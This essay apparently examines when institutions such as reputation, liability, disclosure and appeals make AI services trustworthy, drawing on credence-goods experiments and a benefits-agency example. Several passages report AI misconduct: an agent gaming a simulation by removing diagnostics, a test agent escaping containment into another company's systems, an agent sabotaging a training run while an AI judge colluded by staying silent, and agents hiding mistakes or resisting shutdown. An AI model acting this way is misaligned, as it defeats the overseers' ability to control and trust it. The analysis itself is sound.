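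Resilience is also hard to build. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the same two researchers call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems now poorly defended. Their case therefore supports building these institutions, but gives little assurance that the existing ones are good enough.

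### When a provider has reason to keep its word

Economists have formalized the argument from incentives. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, starts with a seller whose customers cannot judge quality before they pay. In a single sale, the seller does best by taking the money and skipping the effort, so a sensible customer won't buy. If they deal repeatedly, the customer can stop buying after a bad product, so the seller risks losing future profits by skipping the effort.

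Suppose a provider earns a profit of π in every period in which it keeps its word. It can gain an extra g by breaking its word, for example by skipping tests it promised to run. Money in the next period is worth δ times as much to the provider as money now, where δ is between 0 and 1. δ is close to 1 for a patient provider that expects to keep the customer, and lower for one that is short of cash or expects the contract to end. Suppose also that the customer notices a breach with probability q and then leaves for good.

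The future profits at stake are δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which add up to δπ/(1 − δ). Breaking its word costs the provider these profits with probability q, so it does better to keep its word when

g ≤ q · δπ/(1 − δ).

Cabral's simplest model is the special case in which q is 1. The same condition applies to a provider that plans to cheat in every period until somebody notices. The table shows the largest gain a provider would give up to keep its word, measured in periods of profit (π = 1).

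| Chance that the customer notices (q) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

Suppose the benefits agency's supplier earns £1 million a year from the contract, has a δ of 0.9, and could save £2 million by skipping a round of tests. If the agency were certain to find out, the supplier would lose £9 million in future earnings to save £2 million, so it would run the tests. With a 5% chance of discovery, it would lose only £450,000 on average, so it would skip them. Running the tests pays off only if the chance of discovery is above about 22%.

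The agency could add a penalty, F, which the supplier pays if it is caught skipping the tests. The condition then becomes g ≤ q · (F + δπ/(1 − δ)). With a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be £31 million, or 31 years of profit from the contract, to make the tests worth running for the supplier. The agency would probably find it easier to inspect the test results.

When nobody can verify the quality of a service, q is low, and this weakens every sanction the customer has because q multiplies each of them. Economists use the term credence good for a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed. Car repairs are a familiar example, and many AI services have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can trace the harm to the product relatively easily, and the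 company's reputation suffers at once. They believe that safety failures contributed to the collapse of Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Those are only a few companies, but the mechanism is plausible. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media algorithms cause, so social media companies have had much less to fear.

Providers can also lower q by not disclosing incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that serious incidents may go unreported. It cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, both of which became known only later.

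Customers also see failures that are nobody's fault. Cabral points out that no honest seller would survive if customers left for good after every failure, but sellers would have no reason to be honest if customers never left. His solution is a temporary boycott. Suppose that making a product properly costs half of what a working one is worth to the buyer, that 10% of properly made products fail anyway, and that δ is 0.9. By Cabral's formula, one period without sales is not enough to keep the seller honest, but two are. An honest seller still loses two periods of business after each unlucky failure. AI providers always face this problem, because every large model makes mistakes. An agency that cancelled its contract after the first wrong refusal would soon have no suppliers left, so it has to judge them by their error rates.

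The mechanism also fails if a disgraced seller can start again under a new name without having to pay again for entry costs such as advertising. A company that has spent billions training its own model cannot easily do this, but a small firm that resells another company's model might.

All of this concerns what a provider will do. Cabral distinguishes this from reputation, meaning what customers believe a provider to be. Warranties can shape that belief by signalling quality.

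### What happens when checking is expensive

The simple model treats q as fixed, but in practice customers decide how closely to look, and looking costs money. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this choice, with users and developers who copy strategies that are working for others. It treats trust as checking less often, as *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) did for repeated dealings in general. Some users always adopt the technology, some never do, some keep checking, and some check only occasionally once a developer has behaved well or badly for several rounds. Developers choose between safe products, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty.

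The model has three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that everybody uses, and safe systems that everybody uses. The third is stable only if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. Even then, if unsafe systems harm users on balance, a market that starts badly can remain at the first outcome, with unsafe systems that nobody uses.

In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, the outcome depended heavily on how much it cost users to check a system. The simulations set the benefit of a safe system to its user at 4, the extra cost of safety at 0.5 and the penalty at only 0.1. Despite the small penalty, developers switched to safe products when checking cost little, apparently because users who caught an unsafe product stopped using it. When each check cost 0.5, behaviour went in cycles. Once most products were safe, users saved money by not checking, developers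 began to cut corners, and more watchful users took over again. When each check cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and adoption collapsed.

This is a theoretical model with invented numbers, and it assumes that anyone who pays for a check learns the truth. But the cycle illustrates a general problem. If everyone trusts a provider completely, the provider loses much of its reason to be trustworthy, so some users, or somebody acting for them, have to keep checking even when all seems well.

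### A model has nothing to lose

DeBardeleben uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for the mismatch between a provider, which can lose customers, and its model, which cannot. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist tempted to do the same would know that it might damage her career. The agent has no career to protect, although its developers may have trained it to avoid the shortcut.

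The obvious reply is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment. Society holds manufacturers and airlines responsible, so they make sure it works. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but objects that liability settles who pays after a failure, and something else has to stop the bad action beforehand. An organisation that fears liability therefore has to put practical controls in place. It can give the agent only the permissions it needs, keep the agent's changes in a separate test area until someone approves them, and make sure staff can reverse them.

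That reply turns much of the objection into a question about competence. The repeated-dealing condition assumes that a provider can keep its word if it wants to, but a provider with a strong incentive to prevent a failure may not know how. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had plenty of reason to prevent this. But DeBardeleben stresses the human choices involved: OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. Sanctions can influence choices like these even if they have no effect on the model.

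Giving AI systems something to lose might make things worse, because an agent that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being shut down.

### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

Penalties deter providers less when the harm is larger than they can pay for. Suppose a small company is worth £10 million, including its future business, and its product has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage. The average harm is £1 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own average loss is only £10,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the average harm by £500,000 a year, but would save the company only £5,000. If the safeguard cost £100,000 a year, a company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it.

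A rich provider does not solve the problem if the harm is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a reckless company's eventual collapse may be little consolation if it has already done enormous damage. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, go further and regard the kind of mechanism they propose as inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm. In their system, people affected by an AI agent spend a special currency to authorise or halt it, and the agent gets computing power only while it has enough support. Broad support counts for more than large contributions, so five supporters who contribute 4 each outweigh an objector who contributes 36. The provider also puts up a bond that it can lose. They leave catastrophic and irreversible harm to a separately certified safety limit, which no amount of support can raise.

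Defenders of institutions can point out that surgery and aviation also involve irreversible harm, but those fields don't depend on punishment alone. Regulators license surgeons and certify aircraft before anyone relies on them, and certification requires evidence that is often unavailable for AI. An agency can require a supplier to post a bond or carry insurance in case it becomes insolvent, but it has to limit what the AI system can do if the harm would be irreversible.

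The design of an appeals process also affects how much harm can be reversed. If the agency wrongly stops someone's benefits, it can pay the arrears after an appeal, but that won't get her home back if her landlord has already evicted her. The agency could keep paying existing claimants until their appeals are over. This would cost it money whenever the original decision was right, but many more mistakes could be repaired.

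### Errors that nobody recognises

Appeals and penalties do nothing unless someone can tell that a decision was wrong. Durán and Jongsma want medical experts to remain at the centre of decisions, but they mention that reliable algorithms could undermine this, because hospitals that hand decisions to them may stop training their staff properly. After ten years of reviewing AI refusals, a benefits office might have few officers left who had ever decided a claim from scratch.

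Another AI model can do the review, but like an AI judge in testing, it may share the first model's faults. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge that reviewed the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. He recommends giving the reviewer a different task or separate information, and sometimes using a system that another team built independently.

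The best reply to this objection is that the people affected often know things that reviewers don't. A claimant knows how much rent she pays and how many children live with her, so she can easily spot some wrong refusals. This is a strong argument for appeals, but appeals miss mistaken payments, which nobody contests, and work poorly when the claimant does not know the rules. An agency that relied on appeals alone would have a high q for wrong refusals and a low q for mistaken payments. The supplier would then have a reason to make the system more generous instead of more accurate. Random checks of real decisions would cover both kinds of error.

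### One fault in every decision

Human mistakes are usually scattered, whereas a model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose an agency has 100 officers who each decide 100 claims a month. Each month brings a new rule that affects every claim, and each officer independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding it. On average, one officer gets it wrong and the agency makes 100 bad decisions, which an appeals office can handle. Suppose instead that a single model decides all 10,000 claims and has the same 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The average is still 100 bad decisions a month, but in 99 months out of 100 there are none, and in the other month all 10,000 are bad.

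This weakens several institutions at once. An appeals office built for 100 cases cannot handle 10,000, and the supplier may face claims from all its customers at the same time. The record gives little warning, because after five years of monthly rules this model would have about a 55% chance of a spotless history. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an extreme case in which one AI agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehaviour destroys data on a huge scale. They regard such concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommend decentralisation.

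However, a repeated fault is easier to find and repair. If each wrongly refused claimant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting somebody to recognise the underlying fault, a single mistake would almost certainly go unnoticed. The chance of discovery after n mistakes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63% for 1,000 mistakes and more than 99% for 5,000. The supplier can then correct the fault in one update, and the agency can rerun every affected claim. With human officers, the agency would have to find and retrain each one who had misunderstood.

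This advantage depends on someone looking for patterns. If officers handle each appeal in isolation, they could reverse hundreds of decisions without realising that the errors shared a cause. The calculation also assumes that each claimant gives the agency an independent chance to notice the problem. If every appeal goes to a reviewer with the same misunderstanding, 5,000 appeals may reveal no more than a single appeal would.

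### Procedures that make a bad system acceptable

The last objection is that institutions may lead people to accept AI systems they should not. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among people subject to some power, that its holders use it rightfully. This is close to acceptance, and Abiri emphasises that it can diverge from performance, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. If so, a harmful AI system could also enjoy legitimacy it does not deserve.

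Abiri draws on research finding that people more readily accept decisions, including unfavourable ones, when authorities give understandable explanations that signal neutrality and respect. If a benefits agency used courteous letters and hearings only to win acceptance, satisfied claimants might appeal less often, which would lower q and give the supplier less reason to fix its mistakes. A procedure that increases acceptance could therefore make the system less trustworthy.

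Technology companies already use such procedures. Meta created an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court and publishes reasoned opinions on the company's decisions about users' posts. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but that they justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. An AI agent might also influence the people who are supposed to control it, which Chandra and colleagues identify as the central unsolved problem for their voting system.

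Abiri's answer is to require procedures that do more than reassure people. Appeals should provide an impartial second look, with published timelines and access for reviewers, and remedies should correct the underlying rule as well as the individual decision. An appeal that meets this standard improves the system. Claimants cannot tell from a polite letter whether their appeal met it, so the agency would also have to publish how often reviewers reverse decisions and what it changed as a result.

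### Where each argument holds

The case for institutions holds when people can see errors, the harm is reversible, the provider can pay, and the reviewers are independent of both the provider and the model. Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. Independent reviewers can find errors that the people affected would miss. A large penalty can compensate for a low chance of discovery, as in the £31 million example, but only if the provider can pay it. The provider's ability to pay matters less when each mistake is small and the agency can correct it itself.

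Refusals of new benefit claims come fairly close to meeting all four conditions if appeals are quick and officers still know how to decide a claim themselves. Mistaken approvals are harder to notice, so the argument holds for them only if the agency keeps checking approvals at random. In both cases, the agency could have good reason to rely on the arrangement without anyone understanding the model or proving it correct.

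The critics are right about an agent that can change every claimant's record or the payment system. A serious error might go unnoticed for months, affect every claimant, and cost more than the supplier is worth. If the agency cannot quickly restore the records and make up missed payments, better appeals and larger penalties won't make it safe to give the agent that power. The agency would have to restrict the agent's permissions in advance, or prove that the software around it will block the dangerous changes.

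## Market experiments on liability and verifiability

Economists have tested some of these arguments by paying people to trade in small laboratory markets. The most relevant experiments concern credence goods, such as car repairs, whose buyers cannot tell even afterwards whether they got the service they needed. AI advice is often similar. For example, a company that sells tax advice from an AI system can answer a question cheaply with a small model, or spend more on a large model and several rounds of checking. Only some questions need the expensive method. The customer sees an answer and a bill, but cannot easily tell which method the company used or whether the question needed it.

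A seller in this position can cheat by undertreating (doing too little to solve the problem), overtreating (doing more than the problem needs) or overcharging (for instance, billing for a part that was never fitted). Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, built all three into a game that 936 students played for money.

### The game and its predictions

Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be large or small, and she does not know which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the buyer. A failed treatment is worth nothing, but she still has to pay for it. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer decides whether to trade. If she stays out, she and the seller get 1.6 each. If she trades, the seller learns how large her problem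 is, picks a treatment and sends a bill.

The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. After each round, buyers learned what they had earned, so they could work out whether the treatment had succeeded and what they had paid. Dulleck and colleagues ran 16 versions of the game, one for every combination of four features:

- liability: the seller has to provide a treatment that cures the problem
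- verifiability: the buyer can see which treatment she got, so the seller has to charge the price of that treatment
- reputation: buyers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before, but don't know how those sellers treated anyone else
- competition: buyers choose among four sellers instead of meeting one at random

If everyone is selfish and there are no safeguards, a seller earns most by giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of a cure, so trading is worth 5 to her, minus the price. Prices are whole numbers and she can get 1.6 by staying out, so she will pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns only 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out, so nobody trades.

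With liability, the buyer is sure of a cure and will pay up to 8. The seller's average cost is 4, so both gain. Verifiability should work through prices. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one makes 4 on either, so the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one, and the buyer can see this from the price list. In theory, either safeguard alone is enough to produce full trade and the right treatment for everyone.

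### What the players did

In the table, undertreatment is the share of buyers with large problems who traded and got the cheap treatment. Efficiency is 0% if nobody trades, and 100% if everybody trades and gets the right treatment.

| Safeguard | Market | Trade | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One seller, anonymous | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| None | One seller, recognisable | 63% | 56% | 27% |
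| None | Four sellers, anonymous | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| None | Four sellers, recognisable | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | One seller, anonymous | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability | One seller, recognisable | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Verifiability | Four sellers, anonymous | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Verifiability | Four sellers, recognisable | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | One seller, anonymous | 82% | impossible | 84% |
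| Liability | One seller, recognisable | 76% | impossible | 72% |
| Liability | Four sellers, anonymous | 99% | impossible | 92% |
| Liability | Four sellers, recognisable | 98% | impossible | 96% |
| Both | One seller, anonymous | 82% | impossible | 81% |
| Both | One seller, recognisable | 76% | impossible | 71% |
| Both | Four sellers, anonymous | 98% | impossible | 88% |
| Both | Four sellers, recognisable | 99% | impossible | 93% |

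Liability made a very large difference in every kind of market, while verifiability had at most a minor effect. In the simplest market, verifiability did not significantly change trade or efficiency, and it added nothing once liability was in place. Sellers subject to liability still overcharged in about three-quarters of the cases where they could, but this mostly moved money from buyers to sellers and did not stop people from trading.

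In the liability condition, the rules prevented sellers from giving the cheap treatment for a large problem. The name "liability" is slightly misleading because sellers did not face damages, and the condition is closer to a correctness guarantee than to a lawsuit. The experiment therefore did not test whether the fear of paying damages makes sellers more careful. It does show that buyers keep trading when they know that the treatment will work, even if they suspect that they are being overcharged.

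Without liability, buyers trusted sellers more than they should have. In the simplest market with no safeguards, they earned an average of 1.00 a round, less than if they had never traded. Buyers learned slowly. In the simplest markets without liability, 57% traded again in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after an undertreatment. Some sellers deserved their trust, since 27% of sellers with no safeguards gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

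When buyers could recognise sellers, but had no other protection and no choice of seller, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment, which hurts buyers far more, did not fall. Reputation therefore increased acceptance without making the service any more likely to work. Sellers earned significantly more, but buyers did not. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting. They note that earlier experiments found larger benefits from reputation in markets where buyers always detected cheating. In their own game, a buyer with a small problem could not tell whether the seller would have cheated her on a large one.

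Competition cut prices by about 2 and brought more buyers into the market, but it did not make sellers more honest overall.

### Why seeing the treatment did not help

Verifiability works only if sellers choose prices that give them no reason to cheat, and they rarely did. In the simplest market with verifiability, only about 4% of price lists gave the seller the same profit on both treatments. The most popular list charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. The seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one, so she gains by undertreating. These prices still look fair, because an honest seller and her customer would each earn 3 on average.

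The working paper behind the study, *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009), reports that undertreatment was 100% when both treatments were priced at 8, and fell step by step to zero as the price of the cheap one dropped to 4. Margins drove sellers' behaviour, as the theory predicted, but this did not help buyers because almost no sellers posted prices with the right margins.

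Some sellers cheated even when margins were equal. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment, but sellers gave 38% of buyers with small problems the expensive one. The right treatment for a small problem leaves the buyer with 6 and the seller with 2, while the unnecessary one leaves them with 2 each. Dulleck and colleagues argue that some sellers dislike earning less than their customers, and the unnecessary treatment let them close that gap without reducing their own earnings. A safeguard that removes only the financial reason to cheat is weak against a seller with some other motive.

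### When AI models trade

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, replaced some or all of the players with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 AI model from Anthropic. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and lasted one round. Sellers who attracted no buyers earned nothing, so in theory they should have been willing to trade at low prices even without safeguards.

Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of safeguard and seller instructions, with AI models as both buyers and sellers. Every AI buyer traded in the markets with liability, and none traded in the markets without it, even when they had verifiability. AI sellers asked for more than a suspicious buyer would pay. Sellers with no stated objective, or told to maximise their own income, generally cheated when they could. Sellers told to maximise the total income of buyer and seller would have treated buyers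 honestly in the markets without liability, but the buyers could not see these instructions and did not trade.

About two-thirds of human buyers approached a human seller without liability, and about 80% did with it. When human buyers faced AI sellers and had no safeguards, only 44% to 50% traded. With liability, they were as willing to buy from an AI seller as from a person. Efficiency followed the same pattern. Erlei measures efficiency as a share of the highest possible income, so a market with no trade scores about 27% instead of zero.

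| Sellers facing human buyers | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI told to maximise the seller's income | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, since Erlei had instructed only the AI sellers to be selfish. It is still relevant to companies that might give a sales system a similar goal. Without safeguards, AI sellers earned more than human sellers even though they drove customers away, so a selfish owner would have had good reason to use one.

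One version of the AI seller had 300 examples of human trading in its instructions. Under verifiability, it charged 4 and 8 for the two treatments, which gave it the same profit on each, and 67% of buyers approached it, about the same share as for human sellers. It then gave every buyer the cheap treatment. The examples made its prices look more trustworthy but did not change how it treated buyers.

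Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the AI-only markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. Liability again produced full trade, but this time it was not always necessary. In one-round markets with verifiability, all the AI buyers approached sellers that had no stated objective, whereas the older model's buyers had been too suspicious to trade at all. These sellers charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and planned to give it to everyone, so on average the buyers would have done better to stay out.

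The same thing happened over 16 rounds. When GPT-5.1 sellers had instructions to be selfish, prices fell and nearly all buyers were trading by the fourth round, while sellers undertreated almost everyone with a large problem. Letting buyers recognise sellers did not fix this. In the version without verifiability, groups of four buyers earned 55 in total over the 16 rounds, when they could have earned 102 by staying out of the market. Buyers could see which sellers had cheated them but did not punish those sellers, apparently because they looked mainly at prices.

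Erlei and Meub's income figures should be used with some caution. When selfish sellers were anonymous, each group earned about 15 a round, but if half of all problems are large and sellers undertreat every one, the average should be no more than 12. The figures for trade and cheating are probably safer to use. Both models are also well behind those available at the end of 2026, and buyers' behaviour changed so much between them that neither result seems likely to hold for AI in general.

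The sellers' instructions mattered more than any safeguard except liability. Over 16 rounds with no safeguards, telling GPT-5.1 to care only about fairness, or only about total income, cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to between 2% and 6%. A company can give its AI system such goals, which a regulator cannot do with a human mechanic. But the company may not want to, because sellers told to care only about total income set their prices so low that they lost money.

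### Disclosing what the AI is told to do

If instructions matter this much, it might help to show them to buyers. In Erlei's last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. In half of their markets, they could also choose its objective. Sellers most often told it to maximise total income or their own income, while about 20% chose fairness. Human buyers then saw the prices and whether each seller had used the AI. Half of these buyers also saw the AI's objective.

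Without other safeguards, disclosing the AI's chosen objective raised efficiency from 52% to 74%. The share of buyers who traded rose from 66% to 80%, and they moved towards better sellers. The share choosing a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximised total income rose from 20% to 58%. The selfish AI had attracted buyers by charging less. Erlei estimates a gain of about 20 percentage points from disclosure, compared with about 35 from liability.

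When every AI seller was selfish, disclosure instead reduced trade from 70% to 56%. Trust therefore changed in line with what people learned about the sellers, as warranted trust should. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a mechanism can help people tell good providers from bad ones.

The result depends on the disclosures being true. Erlei guaranteed this, and the sellers did not know that buyers might see what they had chosen. A real company would know, and a selfish one would have a reason to publish a generous objective and use a different one. Erlei warns that buyers would probably treat unenforced disclosures as cheap talk. Somebody would have to check that the system runs on the published instructions.

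A true disclosure can also mislead, because a model may not follow its instructions the way a buyer expects. In the AI-only markets with verifiability, Claude had instructions to care only about fairness but still undertreated about half of the buyers with large problems.

### How far the results apply to AI providers

In these experiments, verifiability meant only that buyers could see which treatment they got, not whether it was the right one. For the benefits agency, the equivalent would be a log showing that the supplier's best model had read a claim, or that an officer had opened the file. A proof that the payment was correct, or an independent recheck of the decision, would give the agency much more information, and the experiments are not evidence against either.

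The disappointing result probably also applies to logs and activity reports. The players knew what each treatment cost the seller, so they could in principle work out the seller's incentive to cheat from the two prices. Few customers could do the same with an AI company, because they don't know what it spends on an answer.

The success of liability is harder to generalize, because the experiments enforced it perfectly. In practice, a seller can undertreat and has to pay later only if the buyer can prove her case. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court may be unable to measure some results, such as pain, and that the result may depend partly on what the buyer did.

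Suppose an undertreated buyer wins compensation D with probability q, and the seller charges the higher price whichever treatment it gives. Undertreating a large problem saves the seller 4, so the threat of compensation deters this only if q × D is at least 4. This is the earlier condition for repeated dealings, with compensation in place of lost future business.

| What the seller owes | D | Lowest q that deters undertreatment |
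|---|---|---|
| The value of the lost cure | 10 | 40% |
| A refund of a price of 8 | 8 | 50% |
| A refund of a price of 5 | 5 | 80% |
| Compensation capped at 3 | 3 | none is high enough |

In theory, competition under liability pushes the price down to about 5, which makes a money-back guarantee a weaker deterrent. A low enough contractual cap on liability removes the deterrent entirely. Dulleck and colleagues found 84% to 96% efficiency in markets with liability alone and anonymous or competing sellers. That range is best read as what near-perfect enforcement could achieve.

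Buyers in the game also always knew when a treatment had failed. Someone who takes bad tax advice may find out when the tax office rejects her return, but she may never learn that she missed a deduction. If buyers notice a third of failures and win half of their claims, q is about 17%, and compensation would have to be 24, more than twice the value of the cure. Hidden failures would also deprive buyers of the experience that made them more cautious in the game. People therefore probably rely too much on unprotected services outside the laboratory as well, perhaps even more than they did in it.

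Sellers in the game always knew which treatment a buyer needed, so any undertreatment was deliberate. The experiments therefore don't show how liability would affect honest mistakes, and liability could make some advice worse. Dulleck and colleagues note that when diagnosis is imperfect and buyers can sue over insufficient treatment, sellers have a reason to overtreat. A company that has to pay for every emergency its symptom checker misses may send too many healthy people to hospital.

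The buyer in these markets is also the person who suffers when the treatment fails. A benefits claimant is not the buyer and cannot opt out, so competition and disclosure do little for her directly. To give her the protection that liability gave the players, the agency would have to find and correct every wrong refusal.

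## Experiments on appeals and human review

Claimants may want to appeal a refusal because it may be wrong, but psychologists have long suspected that people also want a hearing for its own sake. They call the subject procedural justice, meaning whether people regard a decision as fair because of how an authority reached it. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, in *Procedural Justice* (1975), tied the value of a procedure to the control it gives people over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), put more weight on respect, since listening to people shows them that they matter.

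Some older experiments support the view that people value procedure because it shows them respect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites Robert Folger's 1977 finding that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. In 1990, Lind and two colleagues found that having a say made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the decision.

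People may value appeals because they correct errors or because they show respect. A courteous hearing that never changes a decision could satisfy people only if they mainly want respect. Researchers can test the two explanations by varying how often a system errs. Suppose appeals correct half of all wrongful refusals. If the system wrongly refuses 10% of the people who qualify, appeals help 5 in every 100 of them, and if it wrongly refuses 30%, appeals help 15. People who care only about correcting errors should therefore value an appeal about three times as much in the second case, while people who care only about respect should value it about the same in both. Most experiments on appeals have kept the error rate fixed, so they cannot be used for this test, but they do show whether an appeal affects how people see a decision.

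### Whether an appeal makes a refusal seem fairer

In a large online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, studied how social media users contest an algorithm's decisions against them. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked users how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decisions were and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings.

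The appeals that users wrote suggest a reason. Users objected to the decision itself, but also to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who applies the same rules to the same post cannot answer the broader objections. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its "real name" policy. An appeal could restore his account, but Facebook might still suspend other people whose names looked unusual to the company. In the researchers' workshops, users asked for representation, better communication and compassion.

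Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 267 people to each read one version of a scenario in which a bank's AI system rejected a loan application from Kim, a fictional customer, and to rate how fair the process was. In some versions, Kim could not challenge the rejection. In others, Kim could object and send new information to the same system. In a third group, Kim could ask a different human to make a completely new decision from the original information. The versions also varied in whether the bank explained its reasons, whether an employee checked the system's low-confidence decisions, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

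Both kinds of appeal made the process seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. The appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the other features did not explain. The employee's oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it made one. Oversight slightly lowered people's ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. Explanations made participants think Kim was better informed, but did not detectably change the value of the appeal.

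Part of the benefit of appeals here is close to circular, because the fairness score averaged seven questions, one of which asked whether Kim could get the decision corrected. Offering an appeal explained 46% of the remaining variation in answers to that question, compared with 10% for the question about whether Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a new human decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed well below zero. Participants recognised the appeal as a way to fix mistakes but still thought Kim had little say, which doesn't fit the respect account very well.

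*What's the Appeal?* (2022) compared forms of appeal. Borrowers in the study cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants also thought an appeal was fairer if they could add new information, and explained that this gave them a voice. Yurrita's team did not find this advantage in its own 2023 study, but its participants saw only one form of appeal and so could not compare it with others. The 2023 study also asked for ratings, whereas the earlier finding about voice came from participants' comments.

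People generally prefer a human reviewer, and Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) investigated why in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They theorised that people see a human as easier to influence, and so as offering a better chance of a favourable outcome. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This motive fits Thibaut and Walker's account, but a favourable outcome is not necessarily a correct one. A claimant who hopes to persuade an officer has reason to want human review even if the agency was right to refuse her.

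### Whether the human decides or only supervises

The finding that oversight did not help is surprising, because 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement in their written comments. Some of them had read that an employee was already involved. The employee in that scenario saw only the cases where the system had low confidence, so participants may have regarded the AI system as the real decision-maker.

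Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested giving the human a bigger role. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers, then showed 223 other people a scenario modelled on a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI system alone decided whether to warn an owner. In the other, the system flagged the property, and a civil servant considered its output before deciding.

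Participants rated the arrangement in which a human decided much more highly. The human's role accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence. Fairness ratings were also about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when a human decided. Even so, the average rating for benevolence was below neutral in both arrangements. Yurrita's team suspects this is because people cannot go to a different provider when the decision-maker is a public authority.

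The team believes this study found an effect and the 2023 one did not because the human had a larger role. That seems likely, but the two studies also used different scenarios and asked different questions. Participants had no information about how well the civil servant judged cases, so their ratings of ability reflect their assumptions about humans and machines.

People's opinions of a decision also vary with the kind of human who makes it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about whether to remove a disputed post, one attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about legitimacy, for a total score of 5 to 25. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms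 and 1.68 higher than juries, although earlier research had led Pan's team to expect juries to do best. Contractors' scores did not differ significantly from the others.

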